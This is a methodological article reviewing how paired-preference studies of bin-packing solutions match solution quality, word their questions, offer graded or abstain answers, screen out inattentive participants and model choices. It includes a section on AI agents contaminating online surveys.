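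However, that figure covers all trials, and the correlation could be higher in the five where the display was reordered. Reshuffling a display changes both its visual order and its diagonal look. Suppose these two differences had a correlation of 0.8 in the five reordered trials, and that diagonal differences were about as large there as elsewhere. The overall correlation would be only about 0.37, because the difference in visual order is zero in the other 18 trials. The regression could still separate the two properties by using those 18 trials to estimate the diagonal's effect, but that estimate applies to the reordered trials only if a diagonal look matters equally in both kinds of trial.

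A regression cannot adjust for unmeasured properties. For example, Solution 2 has a bin that a single item fills exactly, and none of the four numbers measures this directly. Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that such properties may have varied along with the ones they measured.

### Matching on quality elsewhere

Exact ties are easy to obtain in the packing study because every size is a multiple of 5. Two packings either have the same total or differ by at least 5 units. Models learned from data rarely tie exactly, so researchers have to decide how small a difference to treat as a tie.

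One common answer is a Rashomon set, a collection of models that perform about equally well on the same problem. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines it by a tolerance, $\epsilon$, on how much the models' losses (average errors) may differ. Ideally the loss would be calculated over the whole population of cases, but researchers estimate it from a sample not used in training. Two models can therefore appear equally good because the tolerance is large or because the sample is small.

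A minimum standard is looser still, because it rules out bad models but allows some to be better than others. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate models of bicycle rentals one at a time rather than in pairs. All 92 models explained at least 83% of the variation in demand.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, came closer to matching individual pairs. They asked engineering students which of two formulas was more interpretable. One formula came from a search guided by that student's earlier answers, the other from a search guided by a standard index such as formula length. The team paired formulas with the smallest difference in accuracy they could find, but stated no upper limit on that difference. They had 100 stored runs per index, so close matches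 were probably available.

Two solutions can have similar errors on the training data but very different errors on new data. Among the formulas for house prices that Virgolin and colleagues list, one has an error of 18.43 on the training data and 37.53 on new data, while another has 19.86 and 18.57.

Small mismatches in quality are a particular problem here because the more accurate formulas from these searches score worse on interpretability. If one method's formulas are slightly less accurate in most pairs, they may be simpler for that reason alone, and people's preference for them would make the method look better than it is.

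Whether people react to a mismatch also depends on whether they can see it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) paired short and long rules, such as "if the film is in English, then it is rated as bad", and asked which was more plausible. They tried to pair rules that applied to the same or a similar number of cases, and most rules were also equally reliable. The film rules matched less well. In one pair, the shorter rule applied to 995 films and was right for 52% of them, while the longer rule applied to 55 and was right for 53%.

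Fürnkranz and colleagues used the 32 pairs of film rules to test whether such differences mattered. When participants saw only the rules, their preferences did not correlate with the difference in reliability (Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.00, from 160 judgements). When another group also saw the figures, the correlation was 0.24. The number of cases had no reliable effect either way. Hidden mismatches therefore had no detectable effect in this experiment, but they had deliberately chosen topics in which participants could not judge for themselves whether a rule was correct.

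Approximate matching would be riskier for packings, because people can see wasted space and the total is also on the screen. Optimisation software makes it easy to match solutions only approximately by accident. Gurobi's *Solution Pool* warns that if the solver may stop within some gap of the optimum, its list of the best solutions can omit better ones, and recommends setting the gap to zero.

Matching solution quality loosely would be a bigger problem with extreme sampling, which looks for the pairs with the largest differences in complexity. With a tolerance of 5%, Solution 1 without its smallest item would count as equally good, because it packs 190 of the possible 200. It also has a lower compositional complexity than the full version under either calibration. Extreme sampling would tend to pick such pairs, in which one packing is simpler because it leaves out an item.

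## Wording the question and offering the answers

Participants in the packing study saw two packings side by side and read the question "Which of the two solutions do you find easier to understand?" They answered with one of four buttons: definitely left, slightly left, slightly right or definitely right. They had already solved seven packing problems, and they could take as long as they liked. The results might have been different if Pegler and colleagues had made some of these choices differently.

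### Three ways to ask

"Easier to understand" is ordinary English, and "do you find" makes it clear that participants should report their own experience instead of guessing what others would say. But the phrase doesn't specify what about a solution they should understand. One person might choose Solution 1 because they can see that someone could have made it by packing the largest items first. Another might choose Solution 2 because a single 60 fills bin B, which makes that bin easy to read. Their answers look like a disagreement about the packings, but they may only be reading the question differently. Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have interpreted the question in different ways.

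Virgolin and colleagues asked engineering students to judge which formulas were "more interpretable", which is a researcher's term. Students who have met it may apply a technical meaning, and people recruited from the general public may have to guess what it means. The students' answers led to similar rankings of formulas on average, but some students disagreed noticeably. Virgolin and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that people have different notions of interpretability and that a system should adapt to each user. The word itself could also have caused some of the disagreement.

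"More plausible" directs attention to whether something is believable. Fürnkranz and colleagues, who used this wording for learned rules, treat plausibility as whether a user would accept a rule, and they separate it from comprehensibility. In their example, two rules predict a high quality of living in a city. One applies to hosts of the Summer Olympics, and the other to cities with at least one record made there and at least 22 companies or organisations. Both are easy to follow, but people found the first kind more plausible. The word suits rules because they are claims about the world, but a packing is not a claim, so participants might take "plausible" to mean "likely to be optimal", the only respect in which the two solutions are equal.

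Each team used a single wording for its pairs, so their results don't show how much the wording matters. A researcher could easily test this by randomly splitting the participants in half and giving each half a different wording for the same pairs.

Defining "easy to understand" would reduce misunderstandings, but a definition can influence which packing people choose. If the instructions said that a packing is easy to understand when you can see the rule behind it, people would prefer greedy-like packings partly because of the instructions. Fürnkranz and colleagues used dictionary definitions of "plausible", which named no property of the rules. These definitions still allowed different interpretations, from "seeming reasonable or probable" to "possibly true". A safer definition describes what a person who understands the packing can do, without describing what such a packing looks like.

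### What a bare forced choice hides

A group of 100 people who can only answer "left" or "right" can split 50 to 50 for quite different reasons. The table shows what a researcher would probably see in three extreme cases.

| What the 100 people think | Two answers | Four graded answers | Five answers, with "no preference" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody sees a difference in clarity | 50 to 50 | Mostly "slightly", on both sides | Mostly "no preference" |
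| Half find each solution much clearer | 50 to 50 | Mostly "definitely", on both sides | Mostly "definitely", on both sides |
| Everyone sees strong points in both and is torn | 50 to 50 | Mostly "slightly", on both sides | Mostly "no preference" |

Grading the answers distinguishes a group that sees no difference from one in which half the users find each solution much clearer. A designer can show the first group either solution, but should consider letting users in the second group choose.

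The packing study's four answers are still a forced choice, because none of them means "equal". These are the shares in the two studies:

| Answer | Exploratory study | Confirmatory study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitely left | 22.7% | 18.4% |
| Slightly left | 31.3% | 38.0% |
| Slightly right | 28.7% | 29.5% |
| Definitely right | 17.3% | 14.1% |

In the confirmatory study, 67.5% of the answers were "slightly" and 32.5% were "definitely". A forced choice without these degrees would have counted both the same. Some of the "slightly" answers probably came from people who saw no difference but had to choose one solution, though how many is unknown.

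A drawback of graded answers is that people differ in how readily they give strong ones, just as they do with marks out of ten. A cautious person may press "slightly" for a difference that a bolder person would call definite. This does not affect which solution they choose, so a researcher can merge the four answers into two and check whether the results still hold.

### Indifference and conflict

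The table's first and third cases look the same in every format. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a precise account of how they differ. Internal pluralism is the idea that one person judges by several priorities that can pull in different directions. Flanigan and Si add up the evidence that a person's priorities give for the first option, $s^+$, and separately the evidence for the second, $s^-$. They then compute the total strength of the evidence and its balance:

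$$r = s^+ + s^- \qquad \text{and} \qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-.$$

A person is indifferent if the total $r$ is below a threshold $\tau_r$. A person is in conflict if $r$ is at least $\tau_r$ but the balance $\kappa$ is small relative to $r$, meaning $|\kappa| < \tau_\kappa r$ for a second threshold $\tau_\kappa$. Otherwise the person has a clear answer.

Suppose one participant has evidence of 0.45 for Solution 1 and 0.40 for Solution 2, and another has 0.10 and 0.05. The balance is 0.05 for both. If both thresholds are 0.25, the first participant is in conflict, because 0.05 is less than 0.25 times the total evidence of 0.85, or about 0.21. The second is indifferent, because the total is 0.15, which is below 0.25. The usual statistical models of forced choice depend only on the balance, so they predict the same behaviour from both people.

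Flanigan and Si's examples are moral choices. Choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich produces indifference, while choosing between one's mother and 1,000 strangers produces conflict. To look for evidence of these states, they reviewed 20 interviews from an earlier study in which people talked through three decisions about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision in 18 interviews, including 8 where the signs appeared in at least two of the three decisions. The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in any spoken reasoning, so fewer than 18 people may have been really stuck. People will also feel less conflict when comparing two packings than when deciding who gets a kidney.

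To see what forcing an answer could cost, Flanigan and Si simulated people who weigh five features of a candidate, and a program that tries to learn the weights from forced choices. The program assumed that close calls produce ordinary random variation. The simulated people did something else when undecided:

- When they tossed a coin, the rule learned from their answers lost 0.5% of the value at stake in an average decision and 21% in the worst one.
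- When they went by their most important feature, the losses were 1.1% and 17%, and the program gave that feature too much weight in 38 of 40 runs.
- When they favoured the candidate most like themselves, the losses were 2.6% and 39%.

The estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Research on packings aims to learn how much each property counts, so the weights matter more than the average loss. If undecided people chose at random, all the properties would look less important than they are. If they went by visual order alone, its effect would look too large.

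In a second set of simulations, people could say they were undecided, and the program learned from those answers. With both thresholds at 0.4, its error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale that runs to 2. When people had to choose, the error was 0.16, even though they resolved every close call exactly as the program assumed. When the program ignored undecided answers, the error was 0.34. Letting people say whether they were indifferent or in conflict was barely better than offering a single "undecided" answer. The advantage disappeared when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided most of the time. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, but Flanigan and Si warn that real people may overuse the option to save effort. They also warn that the gains may be smaller when the program doesn't pick its questions to be informative.

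### Letting people abstain

Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, offered listeners a "no preference" answer and separately tested whether they could hear any difference. Their 92 volunteers listened to four-second recordings that four programs had cleaned of noise, and to clean originals. In one part, they heard three clips, two of them identical, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right in 1,775 of 2,541 trials, or about 70%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. In the other part, they heard two clips and were asked to choose the one they would prefer for everyday listening, or "No preference" if they preferred neither. They expressed a preference in 68% of trials.

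The two percentages are similar, but the first includes lucky guesses. If listeners either heard the difference or guessed, they must have heard it in about 55% of trials to be right in 70%. This suggests that they expressed preferences more often than they could tell the clips apart. The comparison is rough, because finding the odd one among three clips is harder than comparing two. Still, some listeners probably stated a preference without hearing a difference, even though they could have stated none.

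The "no preference" answer also let Jepsen and Jensen tell disagreement from indifference. They measured how often listeners chose either side and, separately, how far one side was ahead. Some pairs had no consistent winner even though listeners usually had a preference. Jepsen and Jensen note that the ISO standard for paired comparison does not include a "no preference" option and that researchers still debate the option's effects, though earlier work suggests that it tends to improve precision.

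In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested whether forcing people to choose makes their choices less reliable. They showed people menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, and the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". Some participants won a headset, and a winner who had put off the relevant choice paid £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second. Choices were inconsistent if, for example, someone chose headset A from a menu that included B, and B from another menu that included A. According to the *Supplement to "Choice, deferral, and consistency"*, 72% of the people who were free not to choose (155 of 215) had no such inconsistency, compared with 56% of those who had to choose (73 of 130). A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

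Part of the gap could arise because people who skip a menu make fewer choices that can contradict each other. But among people who had to choose, those who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire were inconsistent more often than those who scored as decisive. This fits the idea that forcing an answer adds noise mainly when people can't decide.

How often people abstain will depend on the penalty for abstaining. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people tick more than one item when choosing among pairs of gift cards. Someone who ticked everything on a menu could receive any item on it at random, so ticking both items was unwise unless they were indifferent. People still ticked both in 16% of two-item menus. Listeners in the speech study faced no such penalty and abstained in 32% of trials, but the materials were too different to attribute the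 whole gap to the penalty.

People also abstain for reasons other than indifference. *Choice under Conflict* found that people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted more, and that improving the options could make them put it off more. Some people who press a "no preference" button would therefore have good reasons for both sides. A follow-up question can separate them from people who are indifferent. In their first experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked people after each choice between two headsets whether they had preferred one, picked at random between equals or chosen for some other reason.

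The instructions for the "can't decide" button matter too. In *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020), Bhatia and Mullett showed 58 people 100 pairs of films. Participants pressed the left or right key for the film they preferred, and the up key if they could not decide. The experimenters chose this wording so that participants would neither think they had to answer quickly nor treat deferring as a third option to weigh against the films.

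### Left and right

In the packing study, 56.4% of the answers in the confirmatory part and 54.0% in the exploratory part favoured the left solution. The left solution received 57% of the "definitely" answers in both parts, and 56% of the "slightly" answers in the confirmatory part and 52% in the exploratory part. This suggests that the lean didn't come from people who saw no difference and pressed the nearest button, since it would then have been strongest among the "slightly" answers. Webcam tracking showed that the participants' gaze also leaned slightly to the left.

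Random placement prevents a preference for one side from favouring one kind of solution. Suppose that 60% of people would choose Solution 1 if position had no effect, and that appearing on the left adds five percentage points while appearing on the right subtracts five. If Solution 1 is always on the left, 65% choose it and the researcher overestimates its appeal. If a coin toss decides the side for each participant, about half see it on the left and half on the right, so the average is about 60%. When all participants see the same pair, showing each arrangement to exactly half of them works better than tossing coins.

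Pegler and colleagues explain how they drew the pairs but not how they assigned solutions to sides. Their statistical model, a regression for ordered answers, still accounts for a constant preference for one side. It predicts each answer from the right solution's complexity minus the left one's, and its central threshold sets how often people choose left when all those differences are zero. They deliberately did not subtract the average difference from the predictors, so that zero still means "no difference". The estimated threshold was 0.136, which implies that a typical participant would choose left about 53% of the time when there is no difference. Pegler and colleagues report about 55%.

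The raw share of 56.4% is a little higher than either, possibly because the solutions on the right were slightly more complex on average. In that case, part of the lean was a preference for simpler solutions. The model also estimates a separate lean for each participant, and these estimates imply that about a third of people favour the right.

### Practice and time

Participants solved seven practice problems before judging any solutions, because someone who has never packed a bin can't say much about whether a packing is easy to understand. Everyone got the same problems, which became steadily harder. After each one, participants learned whether their solution was optimal, and if it was not, they saw an optimal one beside their own. After all seven, they described their strategies in writing, made four practice judgements and began the 25 real ones.

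This preparation may have influenced which solutions people preferred. Putting the largest items in first is an obvious way to start, and someone who has done it seven times and just written it down will recognise its results quickly. Pegler and colleagues mention that participants may have favoured solutions resembling their own strategies. The feedback could also have weakened that preference, because largest-first often misses the optimum on the harder problems, and participants who used it would then have seen a better packing that broke their rule. Both studies put the practice before the judgements, so the repeated result does not establish whether the practice affected them.

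An experiment could settle it by randomly assigning participants to three kinds of preparation. One group would solve problems, a second would only read the rules, and a third would practise a different method, such as first looking for an item that exactly fills a bin. If the third group preferred greedy-like packings less than the first, practice would be part of the explanation. Whether that is a flaw depends on the intended users. Practice makes participants more like warehouse staff, who have their own strategies from years of packing by hand, and less like a manager who only reads the finished plan.

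Participants judged quickly even though they had no time limit. The median judgement took 7.5 seconds in the confirmatory study and 10.8 seconds in the exploratory one. Two grids with five bins and eight items each have 80 cells in total, so many participants probably judged by overall impression without checking each bin. A researcher who wants considered judgements may need to encourage them, for example by first asking participants a short question about each packing.

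A time limit would probably make this worse. In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis report that people under time pressure rely more on rules that don't let a strength make up for a weakness. A deadline in a packing study might therefore make whatever people notice first, such as sorted bins, appear more important. Time also affects how often people abstain. Penn Today's *People More Likely to Defer Making Decisions the Longer They Wait* reports that in Bhatia and Mullett's research, people who had not decided after about 3.5 seconds would probably not decide at all. Packings take longer to read than the film posters in that research, so the turning point would come later, but people would still use a "no preference" answer most on slow trials.

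### A sample question

A new study of packings could use this text:

> Both packings use the same bins and items, and both pack 200 units, the most possible.
>
> Which one do you find easier to understand? Understanding a packing means being able to see what is in each bin and check that it fits.
>
> **Answers:** Left, definitely / Left, slightly / I can't say either is easier / Right, slightly / Right, definitely
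>
> **Only after the middle answer:** Do they seem about equally easy, or is each one easier in a different way?

The opening lines state in words that the two packings tie, because a score in the corner of the screen is easy to overlook. The question keeps the packing study's ordinary wording. The definition covers what a person can do with a packing and does not mention order, rules or full bins. But it excludes understanding how someone arrived at the packing, which might weaken the preference for greedy-like solutions, so half the participants should see the question without the definition.

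Offering two strengths of preference on each side shows whether an even split comes from weak preferences or from strong ones that cancel out. With the middle answer, undecided people don't have to invent a preference. Its wording covers both conflict and indifference, and the follow-up question distinguishes them. Because the follow-up adds a click, people should be less likely to choose the middle answer just to finish sooner, though a few undecided people may pick a side to avoid it. A coin toss should decide which packing goes on the left, and the page should have no timer.

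## Checking attention and comprehension

A preference question has no correct answer, so researchers can't tell from a response whether the participant paid attention. Someone who says that Solution 2 is easier to understand than Solution 1 may have studied both packings or pressed a button without looking. To identify inattentive participants, a preference study needs separate trials that do have a correct answer.

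Careless answers distort the results in much the same way as undecided ones. If attentive participants choose the simpler packing 65% of the time and one in five participants guesses at random, the overall share drops to 62%. Participants who always pick the side that looks tidier at a glance distort the results more, because they exaggerate the effect of visual order.

A catch trial needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone finds clear. Pairing a clear packing with a jumble and excluding everyone who chose the jumble would be circular, because the study would remove people who disagree with its hypothesis and then find that the rest agree with it.

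### Identical pairs and a fifth button

Pegler and colleagues met this requirement by making two of the 25 trials catch trials, in which both sides of the screen showed the same easy packing. Besides the four graded answers, participants had a fifth button, labelled "Duplicated solutions". Pressing it was the correct response to a catch trial, and expressing any preference counted as a failure.

The team excluded anyone who failed both catch trials, pressed the fifth button on two or more of the other 23 trials, or did not finish. If someone pressed the fifth button on only one of those 23 trials, the team removed only that trial. They preregistered these rules for the confirmatory study.

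| | Exploratory study | Confirmatory study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruited | 117 | 90 |
| Did not finish | 3 | 2 |
| Used a mobile device | 0 | 1 |
| Finished with usable data | 114 | 87 |
| Failed both catch trials | 14 | 1 |
| Pressed the button on two or more other trials | 30 | 13 |
| Counted in both of the rows above | 3 | 0 |
| Excluded under these two rules | 41 (36%) | 14 (16%) |
| Analysed | 73 | 73 |

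Of the people excluded, 30 of 41 in the exploratory study and 13 of 14 in the confirmatory one had pressed the button too often. The share of participants who failed both catch trials fell from 12% to 1%. The reason for the improvement is unclear. The median judgement was about three seconds faster in the confirmatory study, so people did not improve by slowing down.

### What the rules catch

Consider a participant who presses one of the five buttons at random on every trial. The chance of missing both catch trials is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so 36% of such people pass that test. They must also press the fifth button at most once in the other 23 trials. The chance of surviving both rules is

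$$(1 - 0.8^2)\,(0.8^{23} + 23 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{22}) \approx 0.36 \times 0.040 \approx 0.014,$$

or about 1.4%. The limit on button presses does most of this work.

Other habits lead to very different results:

| What the participant does | Chance of staying in the study |
| --- | --- |
| Presses any of the five buttons at random | 1.4% |
| Guesses among the four graded answers and never uses the fifth button | 0% |
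| Always presses "slightly left" | 0% |
| Notices each identical pair half the time and otherwise guesses among the four answers | 75% |
| Reports both identical pairs and guesses among the four answers on all other trials | 100% |
| Reports both identical pairs and otherwise picks whichever side looks tidier | 100% |

The rules are therefore good at removing people who ignore the screen, but they can't remove someone who looks just long enough to see that two pictures match. Participants can recognise a match without knowing what a bin is, so someone who had misunderstood the whole display could still pass both catch trials.

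Requiring correct answers on both catch trials would cut a random presser's chance of passing from 36% to 4%, but it would also exclude more of the attentive participants. If an attentive person notices each identical pair 95% of the time, the existing rule excludes about one such person in 400, and the stricter rule would exclude about one in ten.

Response times are another possible check. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked people on Amazon's crowdsourcing marketplace to choose between policies for allocating intensive care beds. They removed anyone who spent less than 15 seconds on the first comparison or averaged less than 3 seconds on the rest. Their main result stayed significant when they doubled the first limit and raised the second to 5 seconds, but higher limits left too few people to analyse.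 A limit like this would be hard to set for packings, because a quarter of the confirmatory judgements took less than 4.7 seconds and some of those pairs may have been easy.

### One packing in two displays

The limit on button presses also applied to the two trials that showed the same packing in two displays. Participants who read both sides carefully will see that every bin has the same contents, and may reasonably press a button labelled "Duplicated solutions". Pressing it on both trials is enough to exclude them, so the rule can remove the most careful participants.

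The published counts don't show how often this happened, because they give how many people pressed the button too often, but not on which trials. At most, it happened to 30 people in the exploratory study and 13 in the confirmatory one.

Random pressing is an unlikely explanation for most of these exclusions. If the 30 excluded people had pressed at random, about 19 should also have failed both catch trials, but only 3 did. Of the 13 in the confirmatory study, about 8 should have failed both, but none did. Nearly all of the excluded people had recognised at least one identical pair.

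They may have been careful readers who spotted the reordered copies. The four graded answers had no option for "equal", so they may also have used the fifth button to say that two different packings were equally clear. Or they may have pressed it whenever two packings looked roughly alike. The team has put its data online, so anyone could tell these explanations apart by counting the presses on each kind of trial.

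Most participants did not report the reordered copies. If the analysis leaves out all catch trials, the 73 people in the confirmatory sample pressed the button only 11 times on the other trials, so at least 62 of them must have stated a preference on both reordered pairs. They weren't necessarily careless, since one display of a packing can be easier to read than another. But if the rule excluded people who recognize a reordered packing as the same one, the remaining sample would be more sensitive to order than the public, and the study would overstate the effect of visual order.

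A researcher could avoid the problem by counting button presses only on trials with two different packings. Another solution is to offer "no difference" as an ordinary answer, as Johnston and colleagues did. In their last question, participants compared the policies that two procedures had picked for them. When the two policies were the same, "indifferent" was the only sensible answer, and the researchers removed anyone who gave another. But a random guesser passes such a check one time in three, and someone who always answers "indifferent" passes every time.

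### Testing whether people understand the words

Attention checks don't catch people who try hard but misunderstand the material. Fürnkranz and colleagues found that a check on the meaning of one word could change the result of a preference study. Their experiments on the plausibility of learned rules covered four topics. The first collected 1,002 judgements of 158 pairs, each with a shorter and a longer rule. Participants could state a strong or weak preference for either rule, or no preference.

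Participants first had to score at least 70% on a quiz. Each quiz question showed the same rule twice with its conditions in a different order, so there was no reason to prefer either version. The platform showed the correct answer, with an explanation, after each response. It also hid test questions among the real ones and removed people who failed too many. Anyone who finished a page in under three minutes was also removed.

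These swapped-order questions are the verbal counterpart of the reordered packings. Fürnkranz and colleagues required participants to see that the two versions were equivalent, whereas the packing study excluded anyone who pointed out the equivalence twice.

The experiment tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible, as designers of rule-learning programs often assume. This table gives the correlation between how much longer a rule was than its alternative and how strongly people preferred it. A positive correlation means people favoured longer rules.

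| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgements | Failed the quiz | Correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 11% | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 11% | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | 5% | −0.01 |
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 13% | 0.37 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and showed no reliable preference for films or traffic. The mushroom result looks strongest, but it comes from 25 judgements on each of only ten pairs, and the analysis treats every judgement as independent. Quirks in two or three of those pairs could explain much of the result.

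Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that some participants were misreading "and". In a rule, each condition added with "and" narrows the set of cases. A rule about cities that are European capitals and have hosted the Olympics covers only cities that meet both conditions. In everyday speech, "and" can widen a set. "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that some guests were friends and others were colleagues. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that a longer rule covers more cases, and may find it more plausible for that reason.

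The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found a related mistake. They described a politically active woman called Linda and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second description, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

The second experiment used the same pairs of rules for cities and mushrooms but added quiz questions about "and". In each of these, one rule contained conditions that can't be true together, and participants had to prefer the other rule. Many more people failed:

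| | Cities, original quiz | Cities, with "and" questions | Mushrooms, original quiz | Mushrooms, with "and" questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed the quiz | 11% | 31% | 13% | 44% |
| People who passed and gave judgements | 41 | 45 | 84 | 54 |
| Judgements | 184 | 180 | 250 | 150 |
| Correlation with length | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, where the drop from 0.37 to 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance. Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that misreading "and" explains part of this preference, and that something else must also affect the mushroom results.

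A later experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues suggests what that might be. They asked other participants how relevant individual conditions or attributes seemed, such as a mushroom's odour. People tended to prefer the rule that contained the condition rated most relevant. A longer rule has more chances to contain one convincing condition, even if the others add little. The researchers also tested whether people preferred better-known conditions, judging by links between Wikipedia pages, but found no reliable effect.

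### Did the quiz teach people or filter them?

The questions about "and" may have removed the length effect for cities by teaching people what the word means in a rule, since everyone saw an explanation after answering. They may also have removed it by filtering out people who misread the word, or people who differed in some other way, such as patience or schooling.

A rough calculation suggests that filtering alone is unlikely to explain the drop in correlation from 0.20 to −0.03. 89% of people passed the original quiz and 69% passed the harder one. If the two groups of recruits were otherwise alike, the new questions removed about 22% of those who would have passed the original. Removing them could lower the correlation that much only if their own correlation was almost 1, which would mean that they practically always followed length.

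But both correlations are uncertain by at least 0.12 in either direction. If the true values were 0.12 and 0.05, the people removed would need a correlation of only about 0.36, which is quite possible. The two groups of recruits may also have differed. They came from separate rounds of recruitment, and Fürnkranz and colleagues don't describe assigning people to the quizzes at random. British participants gave about a third of the mushroom judgements with the original quiz and a seventh with the harder one.

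Filtering out participants who answer "no preference" to everything would have had the opposite effect, because it should make the remaining preferences look stronger. These participants pass every swapped-order question, where "no preference" is the correct answer, but fail the questions about "and".

The new questions might also have changed how people approached the task. After a quiz about contradictory conditions, a participant may treat each pair as a logic puzzle and look for traps. That could weaken a preference for longer rules even in someone who had understood "and" all along.

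A better experiment would randomly assign people to answer the "and" questions before or after judging the rules, and would keep everyone in the analysis. Any difference between the two groups would come from answering the questions first. Among people who answered them afterwards, comparing those who passed with those who failed would show whether people who misread "and" have different preferences. This comparison would not prove that the misreading causes the difference, because those who pass may differ in other ways.

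### A comprehension test for packings

The packing study did not exclude anyone for doing badly on the seven practice problems. It calculated an efficiency score by dividing the share of the optimum that a person packed by the seconds they took, with more weight on harder problems. This score is a poor test of comprehension because speed can outweigh correctness. With an optimum of 200, someone who packs 180 in 30 seconds scores 0.030, while someone who packs the full 200 in a minute scores 0.017. The team's selected model of the choices has no term for this score, so there is no sign that efficient solvers preferred different packings.

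A direct test would ask about a packing on the screen, for example which items are in bin B or how much room is left in bin A. With three such questions and four possible answers to each, a guesser has about a 16% chance of getting at least two right. These questions should come after the judgements, because participants who saw them first might start looking for the features the questions mention, such as empty space, and prefer packings where these are easy to see.

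### Participants that are not people

Since 2025, researchers have also had to consider whether a careful participant is human. AI agents, programs in which a language model controls a web browser, can complete a whole survey by themselves. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that the usual safeguards were designed to catch inattention and misunderstanding, not deliberate attacks that adapt to them. According to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), language models arguably answer typical attention and comprehension checks better than people do. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports that an agent built by the political scientist Sean Westwood evaded detection 99.8% of the time.

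Passing such checks is therefore no longer good evidence that a participant is human. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* similarly concludes that careful, coherent answers can no longer be assumed to be good data. Identical pairs of packings are unlikely to work better than other checks, because a computer can easily tell that two displays match. The packing study's limit on button presses might exclude a very capable agent that correctly reported both reordered copies as duplicates, but it would also exclude a very careful person who did the same.

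Some signals still separate agents from people. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents take the same survey 40 times each, early in 2026, and compared the results with answers from 3,242 people. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers distinguished agents from people much more clearly than ratings or behaviour such as timing, so agents are harder to detect in a study that consists mainly of clicks. The agents were not tuned to imitate people or evade the checks, and agents that were could be harder still to detect.

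Written answers are not a dependable test either. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors of machine-written text did little better than chance when an agent imitated a whole respondent. A combination of several behavioural cues was, on average, 14 percentage points more likely than the best existing detector to rank an AI response as more suspicious than a human one.

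Participants can also have a chatbot do part of the work. In a pilot study reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. When Fürnkranz and colleagues collected relevance ratings, they checked effort by rejecting workers whose written reasons were shorter than 11 characters. In the ratings of mushroom attributes, this excluded 66% of workers. A worker could now pass this check by pasting in a paragraph from a chatbot.

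Estimates of how many survey participants are AI agents differ widely. In a preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests that separated verified people from three agents. They report that between 6% and 41% of participants failed the tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed. Agents may not account for the whole gap, because people at home may be less attentive than people who know a researcher is in the room.

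For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon's team recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. Their check flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's marketplace and 1% or less everywhere else, and the flagged responses looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. Differences in quality between human participants mattered several times more. Gordon works for Prolific, one of the companies that supply participants. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's check correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, however, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 2%, which is more than the share of agents Gordon's team found on most platforms.

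The packing study recruited participants through Prolific. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, writes that the company introduced its bot checks in February 2026. That was three months after the team finished collecting the confirmatory data, so the checks did not protect either sample.

But the webcam tracking is another sign that the participants were people. It produced usable data from 69 of the 73 participants in the exploratory sample and 70 of the 73 in the confirmatory one. A program working alone in a browser has no eyes to track, although a person could sit in front of the camera while a program answered. Given the findings of Rilla and colleagues, it would also be sensible to check the participants' written accounts of their strategies for signs of agents. Even a few agents would matter if they consistently preferred sorted displays.

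## Estimating which properties drive the choices

Pegler and colleagues used an ordinal mixed model to separate the effects of the properties on the 1,668 choices in the confirmatory study. This is a regression for ordered answers that allows for each participant's own tendencies. It is easiest to understand as plain counting with a series of additions.

### From counting wins to scoring solutions

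*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses a survey of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six European universities in pairs and said where they would rather spend a semester. London won 1,082 comparisons, far more than any other university. Lower in the ranking, the order depends on how "no preference" answers are counted. St Gallen had more wins than Barcelona, 631 to 614, but Barcelona leads by 708.5 to 703 if each "no preference" counts as half a win for both universities.

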